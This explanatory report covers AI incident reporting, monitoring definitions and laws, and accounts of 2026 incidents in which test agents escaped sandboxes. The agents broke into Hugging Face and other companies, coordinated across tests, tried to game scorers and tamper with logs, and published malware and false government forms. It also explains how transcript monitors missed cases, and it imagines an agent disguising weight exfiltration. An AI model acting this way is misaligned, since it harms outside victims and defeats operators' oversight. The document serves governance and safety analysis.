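# Global AI incident reporting and threat monitoring: what to detect, and how to keep it from becoming an instrument of control

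## What incident reporting and threat monitoring mean

AI incident reporting means telling a designated body about an event in which an AI system caused harm, after someone has noticed it. Some schemes also cover events that nearly caused harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had incident reporting schemes for decades. Threat monitoring means continuously observing systems, hardware or activity to notice dangerous events, or signs of them, early.

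AI incident reporting is a new practice. The best-known public collections of AI incidents go back no further than 2018, and legal duties to report are newer still. A United Nations advisory group called for a global reporting system in 2023. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at reporting in nine safety-critical industries and at the literature on AI, and found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is.

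### Four stages of one failure

Wei and Heim borrow from safety science the idea that an incident has a lifecycle, which they divide into four stages. An invented case illustrates them.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent only to rearrange outpatient appointments when a doctor is away. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or other software. The company that built or trained the underlying model is the developer. The hospital is the deployer, because it chose the system and decided what it may access. The model might be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, which the hospital would probably reach through the developer's servers. Or it might be an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, so the hospital can run it on its own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used.

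Someone in the IT department, in a hurry, gives the agent an administrator's account that can cancel any appointment in any department. Wei and Heim call this a hazard, meaning something in a system's set-up or abilities that makes harm possible. It can't cause harm while the agent works on a test copy with made-up patients. On the Monday the agent goes live on the real calendar, the hazard becomes what they call a situation, because the agent is now in an environment where it can do damage, even though it hasn't done any yet.

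Suppose a dermatologist calls in sick, and an AI agent told to clear the morning cancels every appointment in the building before noon, including fourteen chemotherapy sessions. A clerk happens to see the empty calendar and restores it before any patient gets a message. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of something outside the system's control. If the agent does the same thing a month later on a Sunday evening, when no clerk is on duty, and patients miss their treatment, that is a harm event.

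Wei and Heim group hazards and situations together as "issues", and near misses and harm events as "incidents". Issues are conditions and incidents are events, and people find them in different ways. To find the administrator's account before it does damage, someone has to look for it by auditing permissions or testing what the agent does with them. An incident leaves effects that people can notice without looking for them. But Wei and Heim also point out that people who notice the effects may not trace them to an AI system, and fourteen missing bookings look a lot like a clerical error.

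Near misses deserve the attention they get because they account for most of what there is to report. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the safety incidents that staff reported harmed nobody, and less than 1% caused major harm.

Other bodies divide the same sequence differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body whose definitions many others have borrowed. Its 2024 paper, *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Anything that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. The clerk's near miss is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions and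 an incident under Wei and Heim's.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), who edit the AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-profit, agree with Wei and Heim on this but add a condition. Under their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, a near harm counts only if an outside factor prevented the damage. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot would qualify, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually wouldn't. So if the agent's own safeguards had blocked the mass cancellation, the event probably wouldn't qualify for the database.

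| What happens at the hospital | Wei and Heim | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds an administrator's account, on a test copy | Hazard (an issue) | Hazard | Issue |
| Agent goes live on the real calendar | Situation (an issue) | Hazard | Issue |
| Agent cancels everything, clerk restores it | Near miss (an incident) | Hazard | Incident |
| Patients miss treatment | Harm event (an incident) | Incident | Incident |

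Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that in aviation, the industry people in AI cite most often, an "incident" is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but if it burns someone it becomes an accident. Most policy definitions for AI instead follow the OECD and require actual harm, though the laws that impose reporting duties use their own definitions.

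### Telling, watching machines, watching people

Reporting starts with a person who has noticed something. For example, a clerk tells the hospital's safety office, or the hospital tells a regulator. Wei and Heim use "reporting" only for formal, one-way communication to an institution with some responsibility for oversight. They use "sharing" for developers exchanging information among themselves, and "disclosure" for releasing information to the public or to those affected.

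To monitor its booking agent, the hospital could log every action the agent takes and have software raise an alarm when it cancels more than, say, twenty bookings in a minute. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) defines incident monitoring as the systematic collection of data that lets an organisation detect an incident and then understand its root causes. Threat monitoring is broader because it also covers signs that come before any incident, and it can be applied to a data centre as well as a booking agent.

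Surveillance is the systematic observation of people. It is defined differently from monitoring, but in the hospital the same log can serve both. To find out why the agent emptied the building, an investigator needs the instruction that a member of staff typed. Without installing anything new, the hospital could keep all such instructions, sort them by name and have a record of who makes mistakes, who works late and who asks the agent about things unrelated to work. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that logging user data raises a privacy problem, and note that it persists even where organisations pseudonymise the data.

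Reporting and monitoring share a chain of steps: observe, judge, tell, investigate and act. First, a person or an automated system notices the cancellations. Someone then has to judge whether a fault or just a public holiday caused them, and how serious they are. Sidhu and colleagues call this triage, and describe how large AI providers do the first two steps in layers: fast automated filters check inputs and outputs as they pass, slower and more thorough classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for failures the filters missed. The report then has to reach someone who can act on it. Investigation depends on whether anyone kept the logs, the permissions and the record of who approved them. Acting might mean taking away the administrator's account, warning other hospitals that use the same product, or imposing a fine.

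Detecting incidents still requires human observers as well as automated monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the cases. Harm spread thinly over many people may never show up in a provider's own data, in which case detecting it depends on those affected reporting it.

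Incident reporting and threat monitoring differ most in how they first collect information. In reporting, a person decides what is worth reporting, so the receiving body gets only what someone chose to pass on. A monitoring system has to observe everything within its reach to find the few things that matter, so its operator also ends up holding data about times when nothing went wrong. Much of the argument about such systems concerns that data.

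### What the public collections do

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor tracks news coverage rather than incidents directly, and its site calls it an "automated media discourse monitor". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day touch on AI. A small language model removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles too, and if most of them receive a different label from the event, the event's label changes. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the summary and fill in the type of harm, the country and those affected. The system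 collects articles for four days, and later coverage is likely to enter the monitor as a separate event.

By mid-November 2026 the monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. The entries for 12 November alone include a hacker in Ciudad Real, Spain, whom police arrested for using AI tools to break into computer systems, and a forger in South Korea who deceived a court. The hazards listed that day include a German start-up that raised $30 million for military drone software and a US central banker's warning about jobs. Nothing went wrong in either case, and Wei and Heim would not count them as incidents. Two other entries concern suspected cheating with smart glasses in the same South Korean tax accountants' exam.

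The OECD has also published a standard form for reporting incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started from 88 candidate items in four existing schemes and kept 29, so that countries could collect comparable reports. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The AI system's name, version, developer and deployer are optional, as are the date and country. An outsider, such as a patient at the hospital, could therefore fill in the form easily, but a complete report need not identify the product that failed. The framework specifies what a report contains and leaves national authorities to decide what happens next. The OECD intends to let anyone submit reports to its monitor in this format, but its methodology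 page describes this feature as still in development.

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began the work in late 2018, following aviation's practice of archiving its failures (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Members of the public submit news stories, court filings and other documents. Editors attach each document to a numbered incident, so fifty articles about one crash still make one entry. To qualify, an event must be specific and cause more than ordinary friction. It must also pass a but-for test, meaning that if the AI system were taken away, the harm would probably have been avoided or taken a clearly different course. The database records public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. By September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,697. One entry from that month resembles the invented hospital example: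 an AI note-taker reportedly put a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms into an Australian patient's medical record.

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, started in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and has since become an open public-interest repository, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It has the broadest scope of these collections in one respect, because it covers controversies as well as incidents, and ordinary algorithms as well as AI. On its submission form, AIAAIC especially asks for cases with demonstrable harm, or where secrecy about a system seems to have contributed to a backlash.

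These different methods produce different totals. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, while the OECD's monitor recorded 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Neither figure measures how often AI fails, and differing definitions are only part of the reason.

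### What a collection built from the press cannot see

All these collections depend heavily on what has already become public. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page states that incidents reported in the media and in academic publications are likely only a small subset of the total. More importantly, the missing cases are not a random sample.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel with several filters. For instance, someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, and the record has to reach someone who will report it. The biases at each filter multiply. If half of all cases got through each of four filters, one in sixteen would reach the database. A chatbot response that shocks an American user and goes viral gets through easily. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking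 country that marks people down for living in certain postcodes. The harm is real, but no single victim has the money to pursue it and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms, such as growing dependency on a chatbot or gradual persuasion, are probably under-counted because they rarely produce a datable event. Every case in the study also reached it through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than through a child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases that draw on media reports over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations.

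Technical failures are the gap that matters most for threat monitoring. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looked for AI systems covertly working against their users' intentions, argues that the news is disproportionately unlikely to cover niche technical incidents in which nobody dies, and that entries can take weeks or months to appear. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British-funded project, instead gathers users' posts on X about AI systems that deceive them or dodge instructions. It had logged more than 1,600 cases in 2026, according to Dalmacija Danas. This method still misses incidents that users don't notice or choose not to post about.

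Even when the press covers an incident, the public record usually lacks detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that public databases mostly hold high-level descriptions, which are good enough for sorting incidents into broad types, while developers and deployers hold the comprehensive data. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but eight years on they mostly have not. McGregor thinks companies hold back because they fear lawsuits.

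In the hospital example, the press would almost certainly miss the administrator's account and the Monday when the agent went live. It would very likely also miss the morning when the clerk got lucky, because staff who have just corrected a mistake rarely call a newspaper. It might report on the Sunday when patients lost their treatment, if a family complained and someone worked out that the agent was to blame.

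To catch the failure earlier, someone would have to see the agent's permissions, its actions and quite possibly the instructions staff had typed into it. Anyone extending this kind of monitoring from one hospital to many countries needs to decide what monitors must see to catch dangerous failures in time, and who may use that information and for what purposes.

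## The agent incidents of 2026 and how they were discovered

Between July and October 2026, two of the largest AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems and sent invented information to government websites. In the best-documented cases, the agents were taking tests that the companies had set, and no customer was involved. The companies already had step-by-step transcripts of what the agents read, reasoned and did, the kind of records that the hospital in the earlier example would have needed. They still took weeks or months to notice most of what had happened.

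Some of these events are control incidents, in which an AI agent compromises the limits or oversight its operator imposed by taking significant actions it wasn't instructed to take. Others fit that description less well because the operator had set the limits badly or not at all.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people publish and download AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find a flaw in software and exploit it. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its products. It relied on sandboxes, sealed environments meant to keep the agents off the internet.

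The containment failed on 8 July. Agents reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, and broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, did most of this. The test gave the agents a reason to cheat, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

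Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security data, and how a combination of those signals revealed the intruders. Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

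On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm about a different attack, by agents on OpenAI's internal systems. While tracing it, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left in an outside storage account. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. The two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

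The alarm on 19 July sounded at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

OpenAI's staff had also seen signs of the behaviour three times before the break-in:

- On 26 May an internal team watched an agent use an improvised message board, where agents in supposedly separate tests left each other notes, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
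- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared internal server, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight.

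Each time, someone observed the behaviour, but nobody correctly judged how serious it was. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face heard from OpenAI 55 days after the internal team's first sighting.

### The outside investigation

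OpenAI let in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, investigators counted 1,206 agents that should have been isolated from one another but had exchanged over 70,000 messages, and found that more than 700 took part in the attack. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI gives similar figures in its brief: about 1,200 agents, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood contractor, adds in a summary of the investigation that within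 four hours the agents found a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs.

The tampering matters because every reconstruction of the incident has relied on logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. It also says the agents were trying to fool the scorer, with little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers.

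Greenblatt notes that the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. The sightings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July fall outside that period, so the account of why staff let the tests continue comes from OpenAI itself. METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper independent investigation, The Decoder reports. By then, METR had documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies.

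### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. The company began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and by 24 July had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic tried to notify the three victims on 27 July, and had reached two of them by 30 July, when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two had noticed anything.

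All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

In one exercise the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third case an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's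 application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

For the July review, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found a set that the agent had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known cases again and nothing else as serious.

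Further review also changed Anthropic's description of a case it had already disclosed. In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In its later assessment, Anthropic said the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic has given METR broader terms than OpenAI did: an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. Politicians have had less success getting information. Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that it had not released the logs he had asked for or said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

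### False forms on government websites

On 9 October Anthropic published a further batch of less serious cases. It had found most of them by extending the transcript review to tests in which Claude was supposed to have internet access. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In two cases Claude obtained public data without paying the usual fee, and in another it used a flaw in a university's public tool, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

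The visa case involved 20 applications on the US State Department's live website. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), a department official said a model under test had submitted 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts all 20 in 2026, so the year of the batch of 19 is uncertain. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told officials about them on 8 October.

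The dates of the Philadelphia incident are more certain because the police published them. On 18 July a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, and submitted the form. Its instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. The website's spam filter caught the tip, and no investigator saw it.

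Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) adds that the police then found it among the site's tip records. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live web access in all its internal tests, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

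In September, OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal. Geo News calls this the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

### How long each step took

| Case | Event to detection by the developer | Detection to notice of the victim or government | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | Same day | 1 day |
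| Anthropic, three break-ins | Up to 3 or 4 months (April to 24 July) | 3 days, for those it could reach | 3 days |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | About 7 months (January to August) | – | – |
| Anthropic, 19 visa applications | About 13 months, or 1 to 2 if they date from 2026 | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 day |
| Anthropic, one visa application | 4 to 5 months (May to late September) | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 day |
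| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | 9 days | 2 days |

A dash marks an interval without firm dates. For the visa applications, the table uses late September as the detection date because that is when Anthropic told federal officials it had discovered the incidents on government systems. The table omits the Australian case because published accounts of the delay use different starting dates.

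Most of the delay comes before the developer knows anything. In Philadelphia 81 days passed between the tip and the phone call to the police, and Anthropic was unaware of the tip for 72 of them. A rule that gives companies a few days to report once they become aware of an incident could have shortened the other nine. (Whether any law required these reports is a separate matter.)

The Hugging Face row makes OpenAI look better than it should, because it counts only from the break-in to the day OpenAI linked it to its own agents. OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in. If that counts as detection, the failure lay in those 46 days, when OpenAI could have prevented the break-in.

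### Who noticed

The developers of the AI agents noticed none of the five break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's victims while they were under way. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own systems. Anthropic found the other four by reading old transcripts, and found most of the October cases the same way. An outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, found and reported at least one more incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

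The victims' automated defences worked fairly well, but they didn't identify an AI as the source of what they stopped. PyPI's security system removed Claude's package without anyone tracing it to an AI test. Philadelphia's filter treated the false tip as ordinary spam. That was a good result for the police department, but nobody learned that an AI model was submitting false evidence until its developer looked. Under Wei and Heim's definitions, the tip is probably a near miss, and it's hard to see how it could have entered any public database without Anthropic's review.

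Each discovery also depended heavily on the one before. OpenAI could link its agents to Hugging Face because Hugging Face had investigated its own break-in. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had gone public. It found its January case because it was preparing files for METR, and it found the false tip and the visa forms by continuing to widen the search. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic's victims might well still not know about the incidents.

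This makes it risky to compare companies by the number of incidents they have disclosed. OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September, and Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that has disclosed nothing may have safer agents, or it may not have looked for incidents.

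Searching old records finds incidents late and can also miss them. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the three break-ins it had studied most closely. They missed the PyPI case because Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion. Monitors that watch for dangerous actions and block them as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that the company has now put in place, which stops the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

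### Engineering failures or a warning

Some people, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, regard these cases as engineering failures rather than signs of a wider danger. The security company Recorded Future takes a similar view in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. It argues that the incident should put security leaders on alert, though not for the reasons OpenAI suggests, and that inflated claims obscure how AI is changing the threats they face.

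Anthropic believes that none of its four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It found no sign that Claude was pursuing goals beyond the assigned exercise or trying to hide what it did. OpenAI reports that, in early experiments, the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it tested. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

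One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack on a company that had nothing to do with their task.

Anthropic has moved some way towards this second view. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends). It later withdrew that description, saying it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. Researchers reran the PyPI case from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version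 of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

Both readings can be right, since better isolation would have prevented the harm and the models also behaved badly once isolation failed. The evidence for the second point is stronger than it was in July, when Anthropic took some comfort from the research model that had recognised a real target and stopped. Researchers later reran that transcript too, and the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

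## Which events must be reported, and how fast

No law clearly required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell a government about the break-ins of 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal statute plainly covers an AI agent that escapes its test environment, and that none of the known cases has clearly met the threshold in state law. The European Union requires companies to report serious incidents, but its definition may not cover even the Hugging Face break-in.

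### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the Act, lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
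- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The Act doesn't define "loss of control".

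Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. An earlier draft had a broader reporting duty for hacking, but lawmakers limited it to cases of physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The Act's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers stolen weights if they lead to property damage.

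New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, borrows California's definition but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident, but under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't delay its report by leaving an internal inquiry unfinished. That could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff saw warning signs for weeks without grasping what they meant, but only if the event met the definition.

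The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its outcome. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists them as two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining harms. The first report covers basics such as what happened, who was harmed and which model was involved.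 The developer then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 of the same Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. An organisation that uses such a system will have to tell its provider about any serious incident, and the provider will have to report it to the national authority. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*).

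China's main reporting duty concerns illegal content. Under Article 14 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a provider that discovers such content must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also report people who use the service for illegal activities.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
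|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | $1 million for a first violation | Starts 1 January 2027 |
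| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by member states | Starts 2 December 2027 |
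| China, Interim Measures | Illegal content or illegal use | Providers of public generative AI services, to the competent authorities | No fixed number of days | Depends on other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law | In force |

The table leaves out Illinois' SB 315. Fischer and Presta describe it as using essentially the same definition as California and the same 72-hour deadline as New York, also from the beginning of 2027.

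California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. A start-up below that threshold that trained a frontier model and did not report a critical safety incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under that law.

### The federal definition

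On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cybersecurity agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term, ExecutiveGov reports.

In the document, an "SI control incident" is the control incident described earlier, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's oversight or limits, whether those limits are explicit or implicit. A "control near-miss" is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. National Law Review lists examples of control incidents outside computer security, including unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised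 payments.

This definition doesn't mention harm, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox, looks around and changes nothing has still caused a full control incident. Wei and Heim would call the same event a near miss. Companies and governments that exchange counts of "near misses" will need to say which definition they used.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose an attacker hides text on a web page telling the hospital's booking agent to email out its patient list, and the agent does so. The guidance doesn't class this attack, known as prompt injection, as primarily a control incident, because the agent followed the attacker's instruction. The same applies to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. A control incident originates in an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system of any kind or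 its data.

The distinction is useful for repairs, since a hijacked agent points to a security hole and an agent that strays by itself points to a problem with the model or its limits. It works less well as a trigger for reporting. Hugging Face could see that something was inside its servers, but it couldn't have known whether a criminal had sent it. Someone has to read the agent's transcript to find out, and by then a short deadline may have passed. A security company executive also objects, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the document is written for AI developers, although about half the known incidents reached an outside party. The document does recommend that developers notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised, then meet their existing legal duties and voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with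 NIST and the NSA.

A few days earlier, the White House had described reporting as much less voluntary. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, declared that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage, calling this a critical national security duty. It also said it would not tolerate late reports, but named no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The declaration has no clear federal statute behind it, so it is closer to a warning than a rule.

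A reporting rule, or at least a standard, may follow. According to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, the task force had 120 days from its creation around the end of September to recommend improvements, including to how companies report breaches and hacks to federal authorities. Its recommendations are therefore due around the end of January 2027. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that at a meeting on 12 November the vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, but it gives no detail of their content.

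SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules, if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standards then counts as complying with California's.

### Three cases

The third case is hypothetical, unlike the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications. A developer leaves an agent to fix some software overnight. The agent starts copying its own model's weights to an outside server and labels the transfer as a routine backup. An engineer notices the odd traffic and cuts the connection before any usable file gets out.

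| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU serious incident | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No, according to California officials | Disputed | Control incident |
| Visa applications | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
| Weights nearly copied out | Only if the deception clause applies | No | Control incident or near miss |

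China's reporting trigger doesn't obviously fit any of the three cases, because the problem in each was what an agent did, rather than illegal content or a user's crime.

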